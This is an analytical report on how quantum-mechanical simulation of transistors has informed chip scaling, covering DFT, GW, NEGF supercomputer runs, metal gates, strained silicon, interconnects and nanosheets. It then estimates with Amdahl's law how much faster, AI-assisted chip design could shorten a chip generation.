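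Nobody knows the exact form of *V*(xc), so practical programs approximate it. DFT is also a theory of electrons in their lowest energy state, and describes excited electrons less well. Vetsch and colleagues report that it underestimates the band gap, the range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, by a factor of up to two in silicon and common insulators. DFT also gets the relative energies of neighbouring materials wrong, which set the height of tunnelling barriers. If DFT put the 3.1 eV oxide barrier at 2.5 eV, the predicted leakage through 2 nm of oxide would be ten times too high.

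The GW method corrects much of this error. *G* is the Green's function, and *W* is the repulsion between two electrons after the other electrons have moved and partly shielded them from each other. The product of *G* and *W* gives a correction to the self-energy. Many programs calculate this correction only once. A more consistent calculation must repeat the process, because the correction changes *G*, which changes *W*.

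### What a channel of 75,000 atoms costs

Silicon has about 50 atoms per cubic nanometre, so a channel of 5 × 25 × 12 nm, or 1,500 cubic nanometres, contains about 75,000 atoms. The work in standard DFT grows with the cube of the number of atoms, largely because the program has to keep every wave distinct from every other. Doubling the number of atoms gives four times as many pairs of waves to compare, and each wave extends over twice the volume, so the work increases eightfold. Simulating 75,000 atoms therefore takes about 420,000 times as much work as simulating 1,000.

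By the same rule, a smaller transistor takes much less computation to simulate. If every side shrinks to 0.7 of its length, the volume falls to 0.34 of its original value and the channel has about 26,000 atoms. The work falls to 0.34³, or 0.04, of the original, a reduction of about 25 times. For NEGF, the work grows in proportion to the channel's length but with the cube of its cross-section, so it falls about twelvefold.

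Atomic detail also matters more in the smaller channel, which would contain half a dopant atom on average instead of 1.5. Each missing layer of atoms would be a larger part of the channel's thickness. Recent generations have shrunk much less than this, however. If dimensions fell by 7%, as the density of TSMC's 2 nm process suggests, the computation needed for DFT on one device would only halve.

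Simulations can avoid the cubic growth when a structure repeats. Vetsch and colleagues simulated silicon ribbons made of identical pieces, each with only 264 atoms by my count from their published dimensions.

That is all DFT had to handle, and a direct calculation for 42,240 atoms would have taken about four million times as much computation. But the shortcut requires a perfectly regular ribbon. A stray dopant or a rough surface breaks the pattern, and such irregularities are among the main reasons for simulating individual atoms.

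### Why the total can still grow

Total computing can rise even when each simulation needs less of it, because engineers want to run more simulations and include more physics in each. One simulation gives the current at one combination of voltages, and engineers need it at many. They may also want to compare several channel materials, insulators and ribbon shapes. To study dopants, they have to repeat the simulation with the dopant atoms in different random positions. If 100 such arrangements replaced a single idealised device, and each run needed 1/25 of the computing, the total would still be four times as large.

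Modelling additional physical effects can take even more computation. Vetsch and colleagues report that calculating electrons and atomic vibrations together takes almost 100 times as much work as a calculation that leaves out collisions, which more than cancels the 25-fold saving. According to *Parallel Quadratic Selected Inversion in Quantum Transport Simulation* (2026), a modern device simulator should include every atom, electrons entering at all the contacts, rough surfaces, atomic vibrations and the repulsion between electrons. NEGF can combine all of these, but it takes so much computation that researchers usually apply it to only a few hundred atoms.

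Some of these effects become stronger as transistors shrink. Vetsch and colleagues doubt that electrons can cross a very short channel almost without collisions, and so carry nearly the highest possible current. The source and drain are both full of electrons and very close together, so electrons in one may repel those in the other and reduce the current.

### The largest calculations so far

OMEN, an NEGF program from ETH Zurich, won the 2019 Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for supercomputing. Its successor, QuaTrEx, received an honourable mention for the 2025 prize, according to *New algorithms allow scientists to simulate nanodevices on a supercomputer* (Nosengo, 2026).

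| | OMEN, 2019 | QuaTrEx, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms | 10,240 | 42,240 |
| Silicon structure | Slice of a fin, 4.8 nm wide and 35 nm long | Ribbon, 1.5 × 5 nm and 87 nm long |
| Effect included | Atomic vibrations and heat | Repulsion between electrons (GW) |
| Machine | Summit, 27,360 GPUs | Frontier, 37,600 GPUs |
| Time per iteration | 96 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Iterations needed | 20–100 | Up to 500 |
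| Operations per second | 8.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.15 × 10¹⁸ |

At these speeds, a complete OMEN calculation for one set of voltages would take between half an hour and 2.7 hours. A QuaTrEx calculation could take almost six hours.

HPCwire's *How the Gordon Bell Prize Winners Used Summit to Illuminate Transistors* (2019) explains that packing transistors more densely leaves more heat to remove, so engineers need to know where it arises. The original OMEN could handle only about 1,000 atoms when it modeled heat. Ziogas and colleagues divided the work among processors by atom instead of by energy, which cut the data exchanged between processors by a factor of up to 136. In a simulated device of 4,864 atoms, they found that most of the heat arose near the drain end of the channel, which was also the hottest part.

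They also tested whether storing numbers with fewer digits could speed up part of the calculation. This changed the calculated current by about one part in a million with careful scaling, and by 0.3% without it. These figures measure only the accuracy of the arithmetic, and the current in a real transistor could differ from the calculated value by much more.

QuaTrEx's record run was a test of speed. Vetsch and colleagues timed at least ten iterations and reset the self-energy before each one, so the run did not carry a transistor simulation through to a final answer. The model covered one ribbon of a stack of three, with hydrogen atoms on its surface. Even using all of Frontier, they could include only 18,800 energies for the 42,240-atom ribbon, which they consider the lower end of what is necessary. They would prefer about 100,000.

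Luisier and colleagues later confirmed that a full transistor simulation with a ribbon of 25,344 atoms required too much computation. They shortened the ribbon to 21.7 nm, or about 10,600 atoms, and imposed a steady voltage drop instead of calculating the voltages from the electrons. Repulsion between electrons slightly widened the band gap and moderately affected the current. The total current was the same along the ribbon, which is a good sign that the program solved its equations correctly.

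This result gives little indication of how strong the effect is in a working transistor, because the test ribbon had only around 10¹⁶ electrons per cubic centimetre. Luisier told OLCF that the concern is hundreds of electrons in 1,000 cubic nanometres, which is at least 10²⁰ per cubic centimetre, or 10,000 times the ribbon's density. The prediction that repulsion will limit the current in very short transistors therefore still needs to be tested at realistic densities.

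Atom counts from different kinds of calculation are hard to compare. Luisier's group had already simulated 50,000 atoms on the Titan supercomputer, according to Innovations Report's *Nanoelectronics researchers employ Titan for an electrifying simulation speedup*, but left out collisions. DFT without current can handle many more atoms. *Towards exascale fully relativistic pseudopotential density functional theory calculations* (2026) cites a 2011 calculation for a silicon nanowire with 100,000 atoms, more than the 75,000 in the example channel.

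*Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (2026) reports DFT calculations for 100 million and 200 million silicon atoms on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine, up from an earlier record of 10 million. Because electrons in silicon depend mostly on nearby atoms, the method divides the material into pieces and solves each with its surroundings. The work then grows in proportion to the number of atoms rather than to its cube. Going from 75,000 atoms to 100 million takes about 1,300 times as much work, whereas standard DFT would need over two billion times as much. DFT for a whole transistor is therefore within reach of the largest supercomputers, and calculating the current is now harder.

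All of these calculations ran on ordinary computers, which solve the equations of quantum mechanics with normal arithmetic. The quantum calculation that won the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize, for part of an enzyme that turns nitrogen into ammonia, also ran on conventional supercomputers (Swayne, 2026, *10-Member Team Drawn from Chinese Institutions Wins 2026 Gordon Bell Prize*). QuaTrEx can run on a single workstation if the device has very few atoms. Quantum computers are at a much earlier stage. *Training Quantum Dragons* (2026) presents the first NEGF calculation on one, for simplified nanoscale devices.

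## Has quantum-level simulation helped to make features smaller?

Quantum-level simulation has helped to make features smaller, but mostly indirectly. Chipmakers have used it to help decide which materials and transistor shapes to test and to understand the results, but they have relied mostly on experiments to choose among them. The best-documented success is the metal gate, which Intel put into production in 2007 together with a hafnium-based insulator. In other cases, simulation led to a faster transistor of the same size or indicated that a shorter one would work worse.

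A calculation can only have guided a product if it came first, so the dates matter in each case.

### Hafnium insulators and metal gates

By 2003 Intel had thinned the silicon oxide under its gates to 1.2 nm, about five atoms thick, and too many electrons were tunnelling through to thin it further. *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007) describes how the company replaced it. The new insulator could be thicker if it had a higher dielectric constant *k*, which measures how well a material lets the gate's electric field reach the channel. Silicon oxide has a *k* of about 3.9, so 3 nm of a material with a *k* of 20 has the same effect on the channel as 3 × 3.9 / 20 ≈ 0.6 nm of silicon oxide.

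Intel's engineers built simple capacitors from compounds of aluminium, titanium, tantalum, hafnium, zirconium and lanthanum. For two years every material performed poorly, because charge got trapped in tiny gaps that the deposition methods had left. When the team deposited the material one layer of atoms at a time, the hafnium and zirconium compounds became stable. Bohr and colleagues mention no simulation in this part of their account.

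Simulation became important at the next step. The first transistors with the new insulators needed too much voltage to turn on, and electrons moved through them slowly. The team used experiments and "physics-based models" to trace the slow movement to vibrations in the insulator, which disturbed electrons in the channel. Simulations by Intel and others indicated that a gate with far more electrons would shield the channel from these vibrations. A metal has hundreds of times as many electrons as the silicon in Intel's gates at the time. Further experiments and simulations confirmed that metal gates worked, and the team then found suitable metals by modelling many candidates and building test devices.

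Intel made its first successful transistors of this kind in mid-2003. It committed to them in late 2004, when the team had enough convincing data, according to IEEE Spectrum (2007). Volume production began in the second half of 2007. Intel's *High-k and Metal Gate Transistor Research* reports that leakage through the gate fell more than 25-fold in one type of transistor and more than 1,000-fold in the other. The finished insulator was 2.3 to 3.1 nm thick but had the electrical effect of 1.0 nm of silicon oxide, according to Semiconductor Digest.

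This is good evidence that simulation influenced a major decision, although the engineers were describing their own success. It is less certain how much of the modelling was quantum mechanical, because "physics-based models" could include classical ones.

*Expanding Role of Predictive TCAD in Advanced Technology Development*, by TSMC's Wu and Diaz, cites calculations, published from 2008 to 2011, of how impurities and electric charges at the boundaries between layers change a transistor's turn-on voltage. These calculations came too late to guide Intel's first hafnium chips but could have helped with later processes.

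### Strained silicon

Stretching or squeezing a silicon crystal changes the effective mass of its electrons. Their mobility is inversely proportional to this mass, so a 20% reduction in mass raises mobility by 25% if the electrons collide just as often. The transistor then carries more current without being any smaller.

Klimeck (2023), in *NEMO*, makes the strongest claim for quantum simulation here. Gerhard Klimeck of Purdue University leads the development of NEMO, a family of programs that calculate electron energies atom by atom. He says Texas Instruments used one of them, NEMO3D, to invent a better arrangement of the transistor channel, which "impacted billions of chips". In August 2004 the company applied for a patent on the design, which turns the channel to a different direction in the crystal and squeezes it from the sides, at right angles to the current. One of the two inventors,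 Chris Bowen, had helped to write NEMO3D, so the link to simulation is believable.

But strained silicon was already in use by then. Intel had presented a 90 nm process with strained channels in 2002 and started production in 2003. Simulation may well have led to a better version, but it did not lead the industry to start using strained silicon. A patent also doesn't show how many chips use the invention, and the figure of billions is Klimeck's own.

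Strain has remained important. Intel's 10 nm process used its seventh generation of strained silicon, according to Cadence.

### Contacts

A smaller transistor has less room for the metal contacts at its source and drain. With a contact resistivity of 10⁻⁹ Ω·cm², a contact measuring 20 by 20 nm has a resistance of 250 Ω. Shrinking each side to 14 nm doubles this to about 510 Ω. At a current of 100 microamps, the source and drain contacts together use up 0.05 volts of a supply of perhaps 0.7 volts at the larger size, and 0.1 volts at the smaller size.

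Contact resistance is a natural problem for quantum simulation because electrons have to tunnel through a thin barrier where the metal meets the silicon. *Modeling and Simulation* (2013), a chapter of the ITRS industry roadmap, lists contact-resistance models accurate enough for engineering among the difficult challenges for 2013–2020, and suggests density functional theory (DFT) as a possible method.

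A small error in the barrier's height greatly changes the calculated current. With an effective mass of 0.2 and a barrier 3 nm thick, the tunnelling formula gives nine times as much current for a height of 0.3 eV as for 0.5 eV. Engineers can still use such calculations to compare materials if the errors are similar for each, but they have to measure the resistance itself. There seems to be no public account of engineers using a quantum calculation to choose a contact material that then went into production.

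### Replacing copper wires

Copper conducts very well in thick wires. In narrow ones, electrons keep hitting the sides and the boundaries between crystal grains. The effect is strong when the wire is narrower than the mean free path, the average distance an electron would travel between collisions in a large piece of the metal. A rough formula for the resistivity in a wire of width *w* is

*ρ* ≈ *ρ*₀ (1 + *λ*/*w*)

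where *ρ*₀ is the resistivity in a thick wire and *λ* is the mean free path. In a very narrow wire, the second term dominates, so the best metal is the one with the lowest product *ρ*₀*λ*. DFT can help to calculate this product for a metal or compound that nobody has yet made into narrow wires.

Copper has a resistivity of about 1.7 microohm-centimetres and an electron mean free path of 40 nm. For ruthenium, the figures are about 7.8 microohm-centimetres and 6.6 nm. Copper also needs a lining to stop its atoms from escaping, while ruthenium may not. If the lining takes up 2 nm on each side, a copper wire in a space 30 nm wide has about half the resistance of a ruthenium one, but in a space 10 nm wide it has 1.7 times as much.

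Researchers have used such calculations to look for replacements since at least 2014. IBM researchers studied an unusual crystal form of ruthenium in *First principles evaluation of fcc ruthenium for use in advanced interconnects* (2020). *First-principles-based screening method for resistivity scaling of anisotropic metals* (2021), supported by an imec programme with industry, covers metals that conduct better in some directions than in others. *Exploring binary intermetallics for advanced interconnect applications using ab initio simulations* (2025) covers combinations of two metals, and *First-principles high-throughput screening of ruthenium compounds for advanced interconnects* (2026) covers ruthenium compounds.

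This is a sensible use of quantum simulation, because testing every compound in a factory would be far too expensive. But the calculation leaves out much of what decides whether a metal is practical, such as how well it fills a narrow trench and whether it sticks to the insulator. These calculations have narrowed the search for a successor to copper, but they have not yet had an effect comparable to the metal gate's, because copper is still the standard metal for most of a processor's wires.

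### Nanosheets

Surrounding the channel with the gate gives the gate more control, so the channel can be shorter before the transistor leaks too much. Engineers could see this advantage from classical electrostatics, without quantum mechanics. Samsung began commercial production of these transistors, called nanosheets, in 2022, and TSMC followed in 2025.

Quantum simulation is more useful for deciding how thin and how short the channel can be. In 2013, years before production, Wu and Diaz used published simulations of very thin wires to warn that electrons would tunnel from source to drain in extremely short channels. They presented this as something a good model must include rather than as a decision about a product.

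Klimeck's group made a more specific prediction the same year for the industry roadmap. Earlier editions had expected a transistor's current to keep rising with each generation. The group's draft tables showed it falling, partly because of tunnelling. For a 2028 transistor with a 5.1 nm gate, they compared two effective channel lengths:

| Effective channel length | Current when on (microamps per micrometre of width) | Voltage needed to change the leakage tenfold |
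|---|---|---|
| 4.1 nm | 900 | 98 mV |
| 6.1 nm | 1,300 | 77 mV |

In the simulation, cutting the leakage by a factor of 10,000 would take 0.39 volts of the 0.64-volt supply with the shorter channel and 0.31 volts with the longer one. This is a reason not to shorten the channel. Gate pitches have shrunk little in recent processes, which fits this result, but the space needed for contacts also limits how far they can shrink.

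Simulation has also supported a transistor design that commercial processors have not adopted. Wu and Diaz cite a 2012 study of transistors that switch by controlling tunnelling. Its simulations agreed with experiments on existing devices and predicted that smaller versions would outperform ordinary transistors.

### Channels a few atoms thick

Materials such as molybdenum disulfide (MoS₂) form layers only three atoms thick. A gate can control such a thin channel very well, so these materials might allow shorter gates than silicon. TU Wien's *Atomistic Modeling* describes DFT as particularly useful for these materials because it can supply properties that are hard to measure.

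The predictions have varied a lot. Two early calculations put the mobility of electrons in MoS₂ at room temperature at about 410 and 130 cm² per volt-second, whereas measurements on many early transistors gave a few tens or less. When collisions limit the current, it is roughly proportional to mobility, so the currents predicted from the two calculations would differ about threefold.

Stanojević, Schanovsky and colleagues (2025) write in *Is there anything left to do in TCAD?* that the gap between simulated and measured mobility has recently narrowed because cleaner manufacturing and better insulators raised the measured values. This suggests that the simulations were right about what a clean layer could achieve, but did not accurately predict the performance of the transistors that laboratories could make at the time. Stanojević and colleagues add that researchers still do not agree on the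 parameters for MoS₂, especially for collisions between electrons and atomic vibrations. Channels made of such materials are still in research and have not yet made any commercial processor smaller.

### From atoms to the cell library

A circuit designer never sees a DFT calculation. The results pass through several simpler models first:

1. **Material properties.** DFT supplies numbers such as the effective mass, the height of barriers and the energies of defects. Intel's Weber, in *Electronic structure calculations for industrial technology development*, lists several of these as necessary for evaluating a new transistor material.
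2. **A detailed device simulation.** A quantum model uses these numbers to calculate the current in a small, idealised transistor.
3. **A faster device simulation.** Engineers adjust a drift-diffusion program until it agrees with the quantum model and with any measurements. They then simulate a realistic transistor, including its contacts, at many voltages.
4. **A compact model.** They fit a set of short equations to the resulting currents and charges. A circuit simulator such as SPICE can evaluate these equations very quickly.
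5. **The cell library.** Another program adds the resistance and capacitance of the wires inside each standard cell. SPICE then calculates the cell's delay and power, and synthesis and timing software use the results.

An error in the first step can carry through to the last. A gate's delay is roughly *CV*/*I*, where *C* is the capacitance it has to charge, *V* is the supply voltage and *I* is the current. With 1 femtofarad, 0.7 volts and 50 microamps, the delay is 14 picoseconds. If the real current is 10% lower, the delay is 15.6 picoseconds, and a circuit that passed its timing analysis may be too slow.

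Step 3 is necessary because the detailed models take a long time to run. Stanojević and colleagues use a detailed model that calculates the allowed electron waves across the channel and then treats movement along it almost classically. It simulates a nanowire 5 nm thick within half an hour, but a fin of practical size takes one to two days. The computing time grows with the fourth power of the cross-section's area, so halving the area makes the calculation 16 times as fast.

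In design-technology co-optimisation, engineers use this chain to choose the process and the cells together. They propose a change to the transistor or its wiring, redraw some cells, and estimate the speed, power and area of a test circuit. They can then reject a change that improves a single transistor but makes the cells larger. For example, *Materials Technology Co-Optimization of Self-Aligned Gate Contact for Advanced CMOS Technology Nodes* (Kashefizadeh, Fung and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations of the circuit-level benefits of a new type of gate contact and demonstrates a way to manufacture it for 3 nm processes and below.

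Chip density can increase even if no feature gets smaller, as it did when Intel moved the power wires to the back of the chip in its 18A process. Quantum-mechanical calculations may supply some of the material properties, but much of the gain comes from the chip's geometry.

### Where the predictions go wrong

Common forms of DFT give silicon a band gap of about 0.6 eV, compared with a measured 1.12 eV. The number of electrons that heat frees in pure silicon depends on exp(−*E*/2*kT*), where *E* is the band gap and *kT* is 0.026 eV at room temperature. The error of 0.52 eV would make this number more than 20,000 times too high. For silicon, engineers use the measured gap. For a new material, they may have to rely on a calculation that takes more computing power.

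Real boundaries between materials also contain defects that an idealised model leaves out. One trapped electron per 100 square nanometres of the boundary between silicon and its insulator would be about one for every 700 silicon atoms on the surface. With an insulator equivalent to 1 nm of silicon oxide, this charge would shift the turn-on voltage by 46 millivolts. If leakage changes tenfold for every 70 millivolts, the shift would change it by a factor of about 4.6.

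Calculations can still be useful when their absolute values are wrong. In Wu and Diaz's example of a hafnium gate, a calculated energy difference rises and falls with a measured voltage across several versions of the boundary. The calculation can therefore be used to rank the versions, but not to predict a transistor's exact voltage.

A simplified quantum model can also be wrong about the cause of a problem. In the 1990s, researchers were trying to reduce an unwanted current in resonant tunnelling diodes, which pass electrons through an energy level between two barriers. According to Klimeck, the whole field blamed collisions inside the device. The usual model assumed a constant effective mass, which put a second energy level more than 0.1 eV too high. At room temperature, that error makes the estimated number of electrons with enough energy to use the second level about 50 times too low.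 An atom-based model showed that this level carried much of the unwanted current, and that better diodes of this type could not avoid it.

ITRS says that modelling tools "are only as good as the input material parameters" and calls experimental checks fundamental even for methods that start from the atoms. According to Stanojević and colleagues, simulations of silicon are limited mainly by algorithms, because silicon's properties are well known, so a faster program would help. They say that simulations of most new channel materials are limited by a lack of data, so a faster program would not make the results more certain.

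### Machine-learned substitutes and faster chemistry

The most promising use of machine learning is in simulating how a factory adds and removes material. An interatomic potential is a formula for the energy of a group of atoms, from which a program can calculate the force on each atom. A machine-learned potential gets this formula from DFT examples. It generally works as follows:

1. Run DFT on many small groups of atoms, including some in the middle of a reaction.
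2. Train a model to predict each atom's contribution to the energy from the positions of its neighbours.
3. Use the model to calculate the forces in a much larger system.
4. Move every atom slightly, typically by as far as it would travel in about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), and repeat.

The method's computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms, rather than with its cube as in DFT. TU Wien's *AI for Microelectronics* describes using it to simulate fluorine etching silicon one atomic layer at a time, which would take far too long with DFT at every step. The method can also simulate the deposition of thin films. *On Simulating Thin-Film Processes at the Atomic Scale* (2025) argues that modelling surface reactions can reduce expensive trial and error.

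TU Wien claims that these potentials extend simulations "without any loss in accuracy". At best, they match DFT's accuracy, since they also reproduce its errors. They may also fail on arrangements of atoms unlike those in their training data. Small errors matter because, at 300 °C, an error of 0.1 eV in a reaction's energy barrier changes its predicted rate about 7.6-fold.

Machine learning can also improve DFT itself by learning a better approximation of the exchange-correlation term. Microsoft's Skala, announced in 2025, is one such approximation, trained on very accurate calculations on molecules. It predicts the energy needed to separate small molecules into atoms to within about 0.04 eV. An error of that size in a reaction barrier would still change the predicted rate at 300 °C by a factor of more than two. Chipmakers also need accurate results for solids and their boundaries, which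 differ a lot from small molecules.

The evidence of industrial use is better for ordinary DFT on GPUs. Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, calls DFT the industry standard for materials simulation and notes that one step in a chemical process may require thousands of searches for reaction pathways. NVIDIA reports that its cuEST library cut one type of simulation from five days on 64 processor cores to about two hours on one GPU, which is about 55 times as fast. According to IT-Online, TSMC also uses cuEST for chemistry simulations, which run 50 times as fast on average. GamesBeat's *Synopsys builds hardware-accelerated agentic AI stack with Nvidia* (2026) reports speedups of up to 30 times at Applied Materials with a different program, QuantumATK.

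These figures come from companies that sell the hardware or software, or from their partners, and they measure speed rather than accuracy. Standard DFT's computing time grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so a 55-fold speedup allows only 3.8 times as many atoms in the same time. Companies will therefore probably gain more from running many small simulations than from running larger ones.

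Using machine learning to replace a whole device simulation is less advanced. Stanojević and colleagues write that successful examples predict a few quantities for one problem, and that the training data has to come from ordinary simulations. In one two-dimensional example, the time saved barely made up for the time spent producing the data.

### Did simulation choose, narrow or explain?

| Case | Main role of quantum simulation | Commercial use |
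|---|---|---|
| Hafnium insulator | Explained results and informed later versions | Since 2007 |
| Metal gate | Helped to choose the direction, together with experiments | Since 2007 |
| Strained silicon | Reportedly found a better arrangement after production had begun | Since 2003 |
| Contacts | Compares possible materials | No clear case of a choice based on it |
| Ruthenium and similar wires | Narrows the list of metals to test | Copper is still standard |
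| Nanosheets | Helps to set limits on thickness and length | Since 2022 |
| Channels a few atoms thick | Predicts what a clean material could achieve | None in processors |

Narrowing down which experiments to run is probably simulation's most common role today, but it is also the hardest to document, because companies rarely publish the options they rejected. Stettler (2014) reports in *Device and process modeling* that Intel has always placed simulation engineers in its process development teams, and that their use of atomic-scale simulation has grown. Voinov, Keys and colleagues (2020), in *Material Modeling in Semiconductor Process Applications*, also report significant progress in using it to aid development at companies such as Intel. Companies probably wouldn't keep paying for this work if it were useless, but their spending doesn't show how much smaller it made any feature. The ITRS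 roadmap used to include a table estimating how much development time and cost simulation saved, but left it out in 2013 because it needed updating.

Quantum simulation has also helped measure what a factory has made. In 1997 Texas Instruments used an early version of NEMO to work out the thickness of gate oxides from their leakage. Thinning a 2 nm oxide by 0.2 nm raises its capacitance by only 11% but its leakage about tenfold, so leakage is a much more sensitive measure of thickness. In another test, a set of tunnelling diodes had currents that didn't match the simulation. Klimeck says the model was right, and the layers in the real devices were consistently off by two atoms' thickness. The people growing the devices corrected their recipe.

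## How much time could faster design take out of a chip generation?

Doubling the speed of design would shorten a chip generation by about 20–35%, judging by the published timelines of recent AI processors. A generation here is the time from the start of work on a new chip to its use in volume. After tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, the chip still has to be made, tested, often corrected, and then produced in quantity, which takes about one to two years however quickly the design was finished.

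### From the first idea to volume production

Chip companies rarely publish full schedules, so the durations here come from several projects. The first stage is architecture research. Gerard Williams III, a former Apple chip architect, says AI has cut this stage from 7–12 months to 2–3 months at his company, Nuvacore (Levytam, 2026, *Former Apple Chip Architect Says AI Cuts Months From Early CPU Design*).

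RTL design and verification usually take the longest. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports from expert interviews that they take 12 to 14 months of a two-year design cycle. That leaves 10 to 12 months for architecture and physical design. Physical design is slow mainly because engineers repeat it. Chen, Ganesh and colleagues write in *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) that repeated rounds of routing, simulation and verification delay large designs by weeks.

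Foundries typically need 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer. At that rate, a chip with 89 masks, like NVIDIA's H100, spends three to four and a half months in the factory. Making the masks and packaging the finished chip add several weeks each. Jalapeño's dates fit this estimate. It taped out in November 2025, and by late August 2026 OpenAI had been testing real chips for three months, according to Shan and colleagues. Masks, wafers and packaging therefore took about six months.

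| Stage | Approximate duration |
|---|---|
| Architecture research | 7–12 months without AI |
| RTL and verification | 12–14 months |
| Physical design | Several months, in rounds that can each take weeks |
| Masks, wafers and packaging | 6 months |
| Laboratory tests | 3 months or more |
| Correction | Several months for each new version |
| Increase to full volume | About a year |

The last figure is the gap between Jalapeño's planned first deployment and the bulk of its production. The rows should not be added together, because they describe different chips and the stages overlap. For example, engineers start verification while they are still writing RTL, and companies ship their first chips long before production reaches full volume.

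### Half the time goes on verification

The best-known data on chip projects come from a survey that Siemens and the Wilson Research Group have run since 2007. The newest edition, the *2026 Functional Verification Study*, has 604 participants, of whom 320 work on purpose-built chips and 284 on FPGAs. Those working on purpose-built chips estimated that verification takes 49% of project time on average.

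Only 5% of the first group achieved first-silicon success, meaning the first version they manufactured was good enough to go into production. The rest needed at least one respin, a corrected version made with new masks.

| Survey | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 14% | 75% |
| 2026 | 5% | Most |

The figures for 2022 come from Siemens. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives the share of late projects in 2024 and says that first-silicon success used to be around 30%.

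Part of the fall from 24% to 14% could come from a change in who answered the survey, so the real decline is uncertain. Siemens's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that participants up to 2022 came from industry lists, including members of the company's training site. Since 2024, a commercial sample provider has recruited participants and screened them for relevant experience.

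The fall from 14% to 5% is more convincing because both surveys used the new method. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that the 2024 survey had 597 participants from around the world. In 2026, 5% was only 16 of 320 participants, but a random sample of 320 would have a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, much less than the fall. The mix of projects may still have changed, since processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to verify, were especially common in 2026. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the 2024 decline was especially steep among companies that used to buy chips and had begun to design their own, such as carmakers and cloud providers.

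A respin also doesn't always mean that a design failed. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four, and Jalapeño's second version is more efficient than its first.

AI has not yet reversed the trend. Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of participants use AI for verification beyond pilot projects. The benefits they report most often are better productivity and faster debugging. But only 9.0% have integrated it broadly, and the survey counts older machine-learning methods as AI. Many of these projects must have begun before today's agents existed. Harry Foster, who runs the survey, warns in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* that the survey does not establish a cause for the decline. The difficulty of verifying chips may have grown faster than the tools improved.

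Preventing a respin can save more time than speeding up verification. If verification takes 49% of an 18-month design project, doubling its speed saves at most 4.4 months. A full respin could take nine months, based on Jalapeño's schedule. Its second version was in the factory three months after the first chips arrived, and masks, wafers and packaging had taken six months the first time. A correction that changes only the wiring takes less time, because a foundry can hold back half-finished wafers and add the new wiring to them.

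Whether AI can prevent respins depends on what causes them. Schirrmeister attributed 70% of respins to design errors that follow from changes in the specification, and an AI agent working from an outdated specification would make the same errors.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, the chief architect of IBM's System/360, argued that adding processors to a computer would help less than people hoped, because some parts of a program have to run one after another. The formula that now bears his name applies to any process with a part that cannot be sped up. If a fraction *p* of the original time becomes *s* times as fast, then

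overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a chip takes 18 months to design and 12 months to make, test and bring into use. Design is 18/30 of the total, so *p* = 0.6. Doubling the speed of design gives an overall speed-up of 1 / (0.4 + 0.3) = 1.43, and the generation shrinks from 30 months to 21. If design took no time at all, the speed-up would be 1 / 0.4 = 2.5, and the generation would still last 12 months.

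The table repeats the calculation with published durations. The second row combines Huxiu's two-year design cycle with the ten months NVIDIA's Rubin processor took to go from tape-out in October 2025 to first shipments in August 2026. The last two rows both use Jalapeño's 16 months of design but have different end points.

| Case | Design (months) | After tape-out | Total | Total if design is twice as fast | Total if design is instant |
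|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 18 | 12 | 30 | 21 | 12 |
| Typical design, Rubin's production, to first shipments | 24 | 10 | 34 | 22 | 10 |
| Jalapeño, to planned first use | 16 | 13 | 29 | 21 | 13 |
| Jalapeño, to most of its production | 16 | 25 | 41 | 33 | 25 |

The time saved depends heavily on what counts as the end of a chip generation. A company that wants to start using its chip benefits greatly from faster design, but one that needs hundreds of thousands of chips also has to wait for the foundry, the memory suppliers and the packaging lines.

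Amdahl's law also helps to interpret advertised speed-ups. Design & Reuse's *Siemens EDA Says AI Can Cut Chip Design Time* reports a claimed speed-up of up to ten times. If that applied to the whole two-year design cycle in the second row, the generation would fall from 34 months to 12.4, an overall speed-up of 2.7 times. If it applied only to RTL and verification, which take about 13 months, the generation would fall to about 22 months, an overall speed-up of 1.5 times.

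The simple calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because AI can also shorten some of the work after tape-out, including writing the software a new chip needs before anyone can use it. OpenAI says its models helped engineers get three language models that were not in the original plan running at high performance on Jalapeño in two months. Shan and colleagues report that the engineers could also test programs on a simulator that predicted the chip's performance to within 5%. In the 30-month illustration, suppose that testing and software take up half of the 12 months after tape-out. If this work also became twice as fast, the generation would take 18 months instead of 21, with nine months before tape-out, an unchanged six for masks, wafers and packaging, and three for testing and software.

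### Processes, machines and factories take longer

A chip design that is finished early still has to be made with an existing manufacturing process. TSMC began volume production of its 5 nm process in 2020, its 3 nm process about two and a half years later, at the end of 2022, and its 2 nm process about three years after that, at the end of 2025. A change of materials can take longer. Intel took four years to go from its first successful metal-gate transistors to volume production.

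New lithography machines take even longer to bring into use. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers started using EUV in volume production only around 2019. A new factory usually takes several years to build and equip. TSMC started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and began production there in late 2024.

A company with very fast designers could therefore release two or three chips on the same process. Rubin and Jalapeño already share an improved version of TSMC's 3 nm process, although they have quite different predecessors and origins. Successive chips on one process can still improve through better architecture, larger packages and faster memory, but their transistors stay much the same.

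### Yearly releases do not mean one-year designs

NVIDIA now releases AI processors yearly, but its new architectures still come about two years apart: Ampere in 2020, Hopper in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026. The 2025 release, Blackwell Ultra, was an upgraded version that reuses much of the Blackwell design, so the yearly releases don't show that NVIDIA designs a processor in a year. The company also has far more money for engineers than before. Its research and development spending rose from $5.3 billion in the 2022 financial year to $12.9 billion in the 2025 financial year.

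The interval between releases and the time each chip takes are connected by a simple rule:

projects in progress = releases per year × years per project

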